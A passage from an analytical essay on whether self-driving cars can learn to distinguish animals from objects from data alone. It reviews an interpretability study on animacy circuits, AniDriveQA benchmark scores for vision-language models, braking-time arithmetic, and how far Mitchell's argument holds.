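However, the circuits depended on the type of sentence. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the possible endings, the circuits alone got between 5% and 52% right, while the complete models got 84% to 94%. The models can evidently distinguish people from things in ways that these circuits don't capture. Developers may therefore have no single part of a language model they can inspect to make sure it handles animacy correctly. In addition, all the animate words in the study referred to people.

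Even with these limits, the results count against the fourth premise. Mitchell's examples depend on knowing that birds fly away and snowmen stay put, and text contains plenty of facts like these. But a car can't determine from text that the grey patch ahead is a bird.

### Questions about animals on the road

*AniDriveQA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can apply knowledge of animals to road scenes. It uses 12,820 images from 236 internet videos of animals on or near roads, including dogs, deer, moose and elephants. A model has to describe the scene, identify the species and what the animal is doing, explain how it affects the car, and suggest what the driver should do.

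For species and behaviour, the score is the share of correct answers. For the other tasks, another language model rated each answer against a reference answer, and the ratings were converted to a scale of 100. The table leaves out the scene descriptions.

| Model | Species | Behaviour | Effect on the car | Driving suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 77% | 63.9 | 64.4 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 59% | 67% | 66.8 | 66.1 |
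| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 59% | 87% | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| Ovis-Clip-Qwen1.5-14B | 57% | 65% | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55% | 24% | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B | 51% | 8% | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48% | 18% | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47% | 12% | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after extra training on AniDriveQA | 74% | 87% | 71.0 | 68.2 |

The behaviour score matters most for driving because it covers whether an animal is standing still or crossing the road. Models of similar size scored anywhere from 8% to 87% on it. All eight models are small and open, and the largest current models would probably do better.

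The scores for driving suggestions are harder to interpret, and differences of a few points mean little. Two people also rated some of the answers for effects and driving scenes, and their ratings correlated at only 0.13 to 0.43 with the language model's, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 with each other. The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 52.2 for its suggestions in one of the paper's tables and 61.1 in another.

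Extra training raised LLaVA's behaviour score from 12% to 87%. This is strong evidence that examples can supply what was missing only if the test images differed enough from the training images. Wang and colleagues split the images in half for training and testing, and don't mention keeping images from the same video together. With about 54 images per video, many test images may closely resemble training images, as in the Alberta test, where detectors were nearly perfect.

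When they trained LLaVA on CODA-LM, a set of driving questions with fewer than 500 animal images, its behaviour score rose to 77% while its species score fell from 47% to 42%. So few images are very unlikely to have taught it what animals do. More likely, it could already recognise much of the behaviour and learned how to answer questions about road scenes. If so, its low behaviour score before this training came from failing to apply a concept it already had.

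AniDriveQA can't show whether a model can tell animals from objects, because every image contains an animal. A model that reported an animal in every image would always be right about that. The test would also need matching images of bags, statues and snowmen.

### Knowing in time

Several driving systems, including Waymo's, now contain a vision-language model, but general knowledge hasn't yet made such systems robust. SimLingo, for example, had one of the largest performance drops in Fail2Drive. *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions about dangerous driving scenes, found that existing models did worse on these than on normal scenes, though extra training helped significantly. *AutoDriDM* (2026) examines how a model's driving decisions depend on its perception, which could help distinguish a model that fails to detect a dog from one that detects it but makes a bad decision.

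The car must also classify a shape early enough to stop for it. At 30 mph, a car that first detects a shape 40 metres away has about 1.5 seconds to decide before it must brake. If the vision-language model takes two seconds to classify the shape as a dog about to cross, the car has already gone 27 metres and can no longer stop before reaching it. At 20 mph, the car would have about 3.3 seconds. A fast network that flags the shape as "possibly alive" can therefore give the slower model time to work, provided the car slows down first and speeds up only when the slower model has ruled out an animal.

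Developers can also use the slow model before the car goes on the road, to label recordings for training the fast network. This avoids the delay, but the fast network still learns from examples, so it may not recognise an animal unlike any of them.

### How far the argument succeeds

Whether Mitchell's argument succeeds depends on which data the car may use. If "data alone" means labelled driving logs, her conclusion is mostly right in practice. Logs contain too few animals, and more driving adds new kinds of animal ever more slowly. But a shortage of examples doesn't show that the distinction can't be learned from examples. In the lookalike experiments, networks learned to tell some lookalikes from animals without anyone building in the idea of an animal.

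If the car may learn from any data, including text and internet images, the fourth premise is probably false as a claim about facts, because models trained on such data can state what dogs and snowmen do. Mitchell can reply that common sense, as she describes it, also includes applying knowledge flexibly in new situations, and the results from Fail2Drive and IntPhys2 support her. This reply also makes her claim easier to test. If she is right, cars will keep failing to apply what they know in new situations, however much varied data they learn from. The evidence so far is mixed. Extra training clearly helps on familiar kinds of question, but nobody has shown that it makes a car dependable around animals it hasn't encountered.

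If "data alone" means no built-in structure at all, then data alone is trivially insufficient, because designers choose some structure for every network. V-JEPA's designers had it predict features instead of pixels, and in their tests a network that predicted pixels did little better than an untrained one. But that choice builds in no knowledge of animals, so it doesn't show that a car needs an innate concept of an agent. A developer who wants a safe car can also add whatever structure helps, including a hand-written rule to slow down near anything that might be alive.
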